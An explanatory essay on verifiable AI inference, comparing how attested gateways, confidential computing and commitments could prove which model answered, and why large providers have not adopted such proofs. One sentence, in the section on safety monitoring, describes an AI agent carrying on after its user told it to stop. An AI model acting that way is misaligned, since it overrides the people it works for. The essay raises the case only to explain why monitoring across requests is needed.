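OpenGradient, which runs a network of attested gateways, offers a different kind of evidence. Its customers can reach models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI through a TEE. According to OpenGradient's *Private Inference*, the TEE signs

H(request hash, answer hash, time)

for each response, and the client checks the signature before it passes the answer on.

The signature covers the exact text, which Cohere's certificate apparently does not. But the TEE contains only the gateway. If OpenAI answered with a different model, the gateway would still sign the answer, because it can't check what runs on OpenAI's servers.

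Evidence about a gateway is still useful to people who buy through resellers. If the measured code sends each request to the company the customer chose and checks that company's web certificate, the reseller can't secretly send the request to a cheap model instead. That would address the worst substitutions by unofficial resellers. However, OpenGradient's network validates the attestation when a gateway joins a public registry, and clients rely on that registry rather than checking the attestation themselves.

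These services all depend on trusted hardware. The clearest practical use of activation fingerprints has been in INTELLECT-2, a training project that had the model weights and control of the serving software. An API customer usually has neither, so a network that sold fingerprinted answers to the public would also need to supply a verifier.

### OpenAI's Private Inference

OpenAI presented Private Inference at its developer conference, DevDay, on September 29, 2026. On November 25, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a small group of business customers had begun testing it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that prompts and answers stay encrypted while isolated hardware processes them, in what OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments". OpenAI lists the service as an alpha version with an API preview and has given no date for general release.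 It says it is adding confidential computing capacity for a wider rollout.

OpenAI promises to protect customers' data with strict, verifiable controls that isolate it while the model runs, according to the Chinese outlet ifeng's (2026) summary of the product page in *OpenAI测试私密推理功能*. Neither ifeng's report nor Faisal's mentions any evidence of which model is running. The Chinese technology site IT之家 noted in *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* that OpenAI had not disclosed the technical implementation, the participating customers or the price.

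The public announcements therefore don't show whether the attestation identifies the model or only protects the data. OpenAI could be measuring only a general loader like the one described earlier, which has the same measurement whichever model it runs. To identify the model, OpenAI would also have to publish a commitment and include a matching hash in the signed report, neither of which is needed to keep a prompt secret.

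Private Safety Processing, another part of the same package, also concerns data. It looks for signs of misuse across related requests, whereas OpenAI's existing safeguards judge each request separately. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) reports that the conversations can stay on the customer's own infrastructure, and that OpenAI is developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys the customer controls. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*, the company sees only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer shares more.

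Sai Deep Tetali of OpenAI argues in the summary of a conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, that encryption, confidential computing and attestation can provide strong guarantees about how a company "accessed and processed" data. Such guarantees could in principle include which model processed the data, but the talk is about reconciling customers' privacy with the need to prevent misuse.

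Customers can get attested answers from an OpenAI model today through companies other than OpenAI. Cohere's vaults run OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, and Phala also offers GPT-OSS.

### Anthropic's research and its product

Anthropic has published a design for confidential inference but has not announced a service based on it. Its stated reasons for the research are to protect its model weights from theft and to prove that users' data stays private, and they do not include proving to customers which Claude model answered.

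Anthropic does offer Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a product that deals with who holds the records. It announced the product in September 2026, after a dispute over data retention. Anthropic had begun requiring business customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to accept 30 days of data storage, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton then reportedly restricted their use of Anthropic's models.

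With the new system, the data stays in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's keys. Automated monitoring sends its warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud company for storage and traffic. The Russian site iXBT (2026) reported in *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* that the system was in beta by late November. The stored records give the customer no evidence about the model weights that produced them.

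The following table compares the services that developers can call through an API:

| Service | Evidence about the machine and software | Evidence about the weights | Evidence about one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinfoil | Client checks both against a signed build | Hash of the weight volume, with Modelwrap | Attestation of the server |
| Phala | Client checks the gateway, if the customer lists accepted versions | Only if the measured settings fix them | Signed receipt |
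| NEAR AI | Attestation, with public code and settings | Only if the measured software checks a hash | Attestation of the server |
| Chutes, TEE mode | Attestation, with signed program images | Only if an image or the settings fix them | Attestation of the server |
| Cohere | Client checks both against published policies | Included, according to Cohere, but not shown separately | Certificate for the machine |
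| OpenGradient | Registry checks the gateway | None for models that other companies run | Signature over request, answer and time |
| OpenAI (alpha) | Attestation, details not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

### Half a percent of one market

Attested hosts still handle very little of the traffic for which public figures exist. Miller estimates that they process at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's roughly 25 trillion daily tokens, or up to 125 billion tokens a day.

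Phala accounted for a large part of that. In the month before its OpenRouter traffic stopped on November 11, it received about 40 to 75 billion tokens a day through the gateway, or 0.16 to 0.3% of OpenRouter's total. If Miller's ceiling includes Phala, losing Phala cut OpenRouter's attested traffic by about a third, and possibly much more.

The business had been growing quickly until then. In December 2025, OLLM announced that Phala had processed 1.34 billion tokens in a single day through partners such as OpenRouter. In autumn 2026, Phala's daily traffic was 30 to 56 times as high.

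Phones' requests to Apple's and Google's private clouds and companies' requests to Cohere's vaults don't pass through OpenRouter, so the share of all AI requests that run on attested machines could be considerably higher than Miller's figure. The figure is most informative about developers who choose among hosts on an open market, where attested models have been available for at least a year.

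## Why have the large API providers not made it standard?

Small hosts have sold attested answers for at least a year, but the standard APIs of the largest providers still identify a model only by its name. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said publicly that they are working on confidential computing to protect private data and prevent the theft of model weights. Outsiders have to infer most of the reasons why the large providers don't prove which model answered.

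### What the providers have said

When OpenAI began testing Private Inference, its chief executive, Sam Altman, presented it as a way to win more business. "Stronger privacy protections will make frontier AI useful for a lot more work," he wrote, according to Faisal.

Tetali, who leads OpenAI's privacy infrastructure team, comes closer to naming obstacles. The summary of his talk lists trust boundaries, operational tradeoffs, appeals, incidents and software updates as challenges for systems built on encryption and attestation. Most of these would also arise if OpenAI attested its models, but his talk was about protecting data.

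The design that Anthropic published with Pattern Labs gives an idea of Anthropic's priorities. It requires that a model's owner can confirm that only authorized software handles the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a similar check for customers, confirming that the genuine inference system is reading their prompts, as beneficial but optional. They acknowledge that without it, the customer has to trust the model's owner as well as the cloud company. Making the check optional makes sense when the threat is a thief in the data center, but it doesn't help a customer who suspects the model's owner.

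The table separates what providers have said from what others infer.

| Possible reason | Who gives it, and in what context |
|---|---|
| Too little suitable hardware | OpenAI, about expanding Private Inference |
| Safety monitoring needs to see patterns | OpenAI, about customers whose data it does not keep |
| Updates, incidents and appeals | Tetali of OpenAI, about privacy systems |
| Proofs cost too much | Outside researchers, including Song |
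| Architecture and hidden prompts must stay secret | Song, about what a proof has to hide |
| Providers may not be willing | Cai and colleagues, about trusted hardware |
| Liability, lost flexibility and weak demand | Inferred here from the providers' incentives |

### Is it too expensive?

A cryptographic proof takes dozens of times as much computation as the answer itself, which is a good reason not to prove every answer. Attestation reduces throughput by only a few percent on a busy, well-tuned server, so the slowdown is a weak reason not to use it. Cai and colleagues argue that providers care most about throughput under load, because they bill by the token and serve many requests at once. In their view, the main barriers are infrastructure and whether providers choose to adopt the technology.

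Cost is an even weaker explanation for the lack of salted hashes and signed receipts, the simplest kinds of evidence. They need almost no extra computation and no special chips, and they don't hide anything from safety monitoring. Developers may see little point in them because neither proves which weights ran, or they may not want to be held to a fixed definition of the model.

### Chips that can't vouch for themselves

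OpenAI has cited hardware as a reason for starting small. Shekar, its project lead for Private Inference, said the company was acquiring confidential computing capacity to expand the service, IT之家 reported.

Large providers use a mix of chips. OpenAI's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* lists Microsoft, Nvidia, AWS, AMD, Broadcom and Cerebras among the companies in its computing portfolio. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Unless all of its chips support attestation, a provider has to reserve some that do for customers who want evidence, and can no longer send those customers' requests to whichever chips are free.

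| Chip | Maker | Support for attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Data-center GPUs since the H100 | Nvidia | Built in |
| TPU | Google | None according to Song, though Google runs a confidential service on its own chips |
| Trainium | Amazon | None according to Song |
| Jalapeño | OpenAI | Not mentioned in OpenAI's published test results |

Song makes the claim about TPUs and Trainium in half a sentence, to argue for his own method. The claim may be too strong for TPUs, since Google's Private AI Compute presumably uses them.

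For chips without built-in support, the workaround by Pattern Labs and Anthropic uses a protected processor that controls the chip but sends it unencrypted data. The lack of encryption matters less for model identity than for privacy. Someone who taps the connection can read a prompt, but reading it doesn't change which weights the measured program sent to the chip. To substitute a model, the provider would have to alter the traffic or tamper with the chip. A determined provider could do that because the chip signs nothing, but the workaround would still catch misrouted requests and wrong quantization settings.

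Custom chips could raise the cost of attestation far above the usual overhead of a few percent. *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's first chip of its own, which it plans to start deploying by the end of the year. On three open-weight models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as the Nvidia systems it was compared with. If Jalapeño can't attest, and OpenAI has to keep using Nvidia chips for customers who want evidence, those customers' answers would take 50 to 90% more power than everyone else's. These are OpenAI's own figures, and power is only part of the cost of serving.

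Even if Jalapeño supports attestation, customers would still have to trust OpenAI, which would be vouching for its own hardware as Apple and Google already do. An independent body could inspect the chip's design and supervise the creation of its signing keys, but someone would have to set up and fund it.

The shortage of suitable hardware explains why OpenAI began with a few customers, but not why an attested service would leave out the model's identity. Adding a hash of the weights to the signed report would be a small change.

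### What the evidence would give away

Developers of closed models protect their architectures even when customers lose a useful feature as a result. According to Cai and colleagues, researchers in 2024 reconstructed a model's full output scores by using a setting that adjusts the probability of chosen tokens. Those scores can reveal the model's internal dimensions. Several major providers then removed or restricted the setting, and outside testers lost a possible source of evidence.

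A salted hash reveals nothing about the weights. The software around them is harder to keep secret, because attestation means little until somebody has read the measured code. Serving code contains much of what makes one provider faster or cheaper than another. OpenAI counts its ability to design models, serving software and chips together as an advantage over competitors, so it has good reason not to publish the code. It could show the code to auditors under a confidentiality agreement and let them publish the approved measurements. Customers would have to trust the auditors, but that is still better than relying on the provider's word alone.

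Cryptographic proofs don't require anyone to read the serving code, but they can leak information about the model in other ways. Song says a proof must hide details such as the number and width of the layers, the number format, the hidden prompt and whether the model is a mixture of experts. His current version still reveals the model's rough dimensions.

His scheme would also make some operational facts public, including the time of every change to the committed model, the rules for refusing requests, the deadlines for proofs and a log of outages. Competitors could see from these records how often a provider updates its models. Customers would want the same information, and many would consider providing it the scheme's main purpose. Secrecy is therefore a stronger reason against publishing everything than against publishing a commitment.

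### One name, many identifiers

A single model name can stand for many configurations. For example, a provider might serve a model on three families of chips, use separate servers for ordinary and very long inputs, and compare two versions of the hidden prompt. It would then need 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 identifiers for one name, or 624 a year if it updated the software every week.

Client software could easily check servers against a signed list of that length, much as phones already do for Apple's private cloud. The difficulty is that a person has to review a new version before clients accept it, and a provider that needs to fix a security hole within an hour can't wait for a volunteer to read the code.

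Changes are likely to become more frequent. OpenAI used its own models to write code for Jalapeño, and for some parts of an open-weight model the results ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as versions by human experts. Engineers will want to replace such code often to get gains like these, and every replacement changes the measurement. Providers could give the weights and hidden prompt their own identifier, separate from the one for the serving software. Customers could then see that the model had stayed the same through a week of software updates, though they would still have to judge whether the new software ran it properly.

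Cai and colleagues point out that a provider may balance load by sending requests to a less busy variant of a model, without meaning any harm. If each variant had its own identifier, customers could see the switch and decide whether to accept it. Some would prefer to wait for the variant they had chosen, and the provider would have to keep spare capacity for them. Identifiers would also reveal experiments with unreleased models, although the provider could ask customers to opt in.

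None of this makes attestation impractical, but a provider would have to decide in advance what a model name covers. Today, each team can change its own part of the service without anyone having to decide whether the result is still the same model.

### Screening prompts that nobody can read

OpenAI's clearest statement of a conflict concerns safety monitoring. Some of its business customers have zero data retention, which means OpenAI deletes their prompts and answers after processing each request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains why judging each exchange separately is no longer enough. An attacker can split a plan into harmless-looking questions, spread them over several accounts or present them as routine research. An AI agent may also carry on after a user has told it to stop, which is visible only in the sequence of its actions.

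Private Safety Processing is supposed to find such patterns in records that the customer controls. When it finds one, it sends OpenAI a short signal that gives the type of activity. OpenAI uses that signal to decide whether to act against the account. The customer investigates with its own records and can show OpenAI the relevant text to appeal.

OpenAI began rolling the system out in September, according to iXBT. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that it does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans. As an exception for every customer, OpenAI keeps images for manual review if its systems flag them as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report such material.

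The August announcement doesn't explain how customers could check that the scanning software sends only this signal, or how OpenAI would know if a malicious customer had deleted the incriminating exchanges from its own storage. Attestation could help customers by showing which scanning program ran. OpenAI's server could keep a running hash of each account's exchanges, which would reveal any gap in the customer's records.

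All of these difficulties come from hiding prompts, which a provider doesn't have to do to prove which model answered. It could run an attested server whose measured program openly sends a copy of every request to the provider's monitoring system. Customers would get evidence about the model but no extra privacy. The services on sale combine the two because they advertise privacy. The need for monitoring is therefore a poor reason to withhold evidence about the model, though it does justify caution about hiding prompts.

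If safety filters are part of the measured software, and anyone can read that software, attackers can study the filters and look for gaps. A provider could commit to the filter's weights without publishing them, as it would for the main model. A hidden restriction like the one in Claude Fable 5 would be harder to keep from auditors who could inspect the committed configuration, and the provider might see that as a disadvantage.

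### A promise that customers can check

The providers' incentives look more important now that the technical objections have weakened. The following motives can matter even if no large provider admits to them.

Evidence for every answer would make it much easier for customers to claim compensation. During Anthropic's routing error in August 2025, customers could complain that Claude had become worse but couldn't show which of their requests had gone to the wrong servers. With an attested configuration on each answer, they could have counted the affected answers and asked for refunds. Lawyers might also argue that a published commitment is a stricter promise than a model name.

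Even an honest provider could sometimes fail to prove an answer, which could cause trouble too. Song's design aims to keep the chance of this to at most 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. At that rate, a provider serving a billion answers a day could still fail to prove about 950 of them. Its terms of service would need to distinguish a missing proof from a broken promise, and customers would have reason to worry that it would excuse too many missing proofs as honest failures.

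A provider would also lose the freedom to save computing power by quietly compressing a model at busy times or shortening its reasoning, if the evidence covers those settings. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand, and a company that keeps to such a rule would lose little by proving it. But even a provider that has never made such cuts in secret may want to keep the option, especially when it is short of chips. Under a commitment, it could still change the model openly, but it would have to announce the change and might anger some customers.

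Customers seem to ask mainly about their data. In August, *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) quoted the security chief of the software company Glean, who said business adoption "depends solely on customer control of data". The head of another company, Level AI, wanted control over how providers store data and use it for training. Neither mentioned which model processes the data. Two executives' comments on a privacy product are weak evidence of general demand, and customers who have never heard of model substitution won't ask for protection against it. Still, a product manager who listened to such customers would build Private Inference before a proof of model identity.

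The lack of a common format makes it harder for providers to start. Phala, Cohere and OpenGradient each supply a different kind of evidence with their answers, so a customer can't easily compare them or write one program that checks them all. Cai and colleagues called for standard protocols for verifiable inference in 2025. A large provider that moved first would have to design its own format and might have to replace it later, but it could also expect to shape the eventual standard, which often justifies the extra work.

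### Why honesty hasn't been a selling point

An honest provider should gain from offering evidence that a dishonest one can't produce. Once one provider offers it, customers may wonder why the others don't, which gives the other honest providers a reason to follow. Economists have long made this argument about sellers who can disclose the quality of their goods.

The same evidence could protect a provider from false accusations. Users regularly suspect that a company has secretly replaced a model with a cheaper one. Anthropic's account of its two documented episodes of declining quality suggests that the weights stayed the same in both. With attestation already in place, it could have shown this on the first day. But evidence about the weights alone might have backfired, because customers were right that the answers had got worse and it would have sounded like an evasion.

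OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to compete in this way on privacy. ifeng predicts that cautious businesses may soon require providers to protect customers' data by technical means.

Privacy is a stronger selling point than proof of which model answered. A hospital or bank may be unable to use a model at all if the provider can read its records, so a privacy guarantee brings in new business. Doubts about which model answered rarely stop a sale, since most customers already trust OpenAI to run OpenAI's models.

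Privacy can also reduce a provider's legal exposure. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* cites the New York Times's copyright lawsuit, in which OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats. A company that can't read its customers' conversations may have less to hand over. Evidence of model identity can instead increase legal exposure, because it creates records that customers can use against the provider.

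Attested hosts of open-weight models also advertise confidentiality, although identity might be expected to matter more in that market, where customers choose between companies that claim to run the same model. Part of the reason may be that disclosure can make a host look worse unless customers notice which competitors disclose nothing. NEAR AI's public settings show that one of its models uses 4-bit weights. A competitor that does the same without saying so appears to offer the better product to a customer who reads only the model name.

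Customers who see the word "attested" on a product page may assume that the provider has proved which model it runs, even when the attestation covers only the machine and a general loading program. A provider can then offer the weaker guarantee and still get most of the credit for the stronger one.

### Who could insist on it?

Large business customers are in the best position to ask for proof of which model answered, particularly those now talking to OpenAI about Private Inference, because they will already be connecting to attested machines. They could require the signed report to include a hash of the weights and configuration, and require OpenAI to publish a matching commitment before the contract starts. If the customer is a bank that may have to explain a decision two years later, the contract should also require the provider to keep the evidence and state how much of it may go missing.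 Private contracts may do nothing for everyone else, so a buyer that wants a wider effect has to insist that the commitment is public.

Marketplaces such as OpenRouter have more influence over hosts of open-weight models than over OpenAI or Anthropic, which can sell directly to customers and could leave. OpenRouter has shown that it can enforce conditions by removing three hosts after attackers stole customers' data from them. It could require every host to state the precision and root hash of each model it serves, and it could list hosts with attestation for those values in a separate category. A host that compressed its models would then have to say so or make a false statement that a rerun could expose. Listing attested hosts first would give them a commercial advantage.

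OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company. They could record a hash of the weights and configuration they test, publish it with their results, and later return at short notice to compare it with what the servers have loaded. OpenAI's description of the program does not list model identity as a subject, and the assessors work there by agreement with OpenAI. But they could make the hash a condition of publishing any result, since an evaluation that nobody can match to a served model soon loses its value.

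Regulators could remove the disadvantage of moving first by applying one rule to every provider. A modest rule would require a developer to commit to the weights and configuration behind each safety evaluation, and to log every later change. Inspectors could compare the log with the servers without publishing any secrets. For high-risk uses such as medicine or hiring, a stricter rule could require evidence with each answer.

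The stricter rule would need careful wording. If it named a particular technology, it could force providers to use Nvidia's chips instead of their own, at considerable cost. If it asked only for "appropriate assurance", providers could satisfy it with signed receipts that repeat the model's name. An effective rule would specify what the evidence must establish, who other than the provider must be able to check it, and how soon the provider must report a failure.
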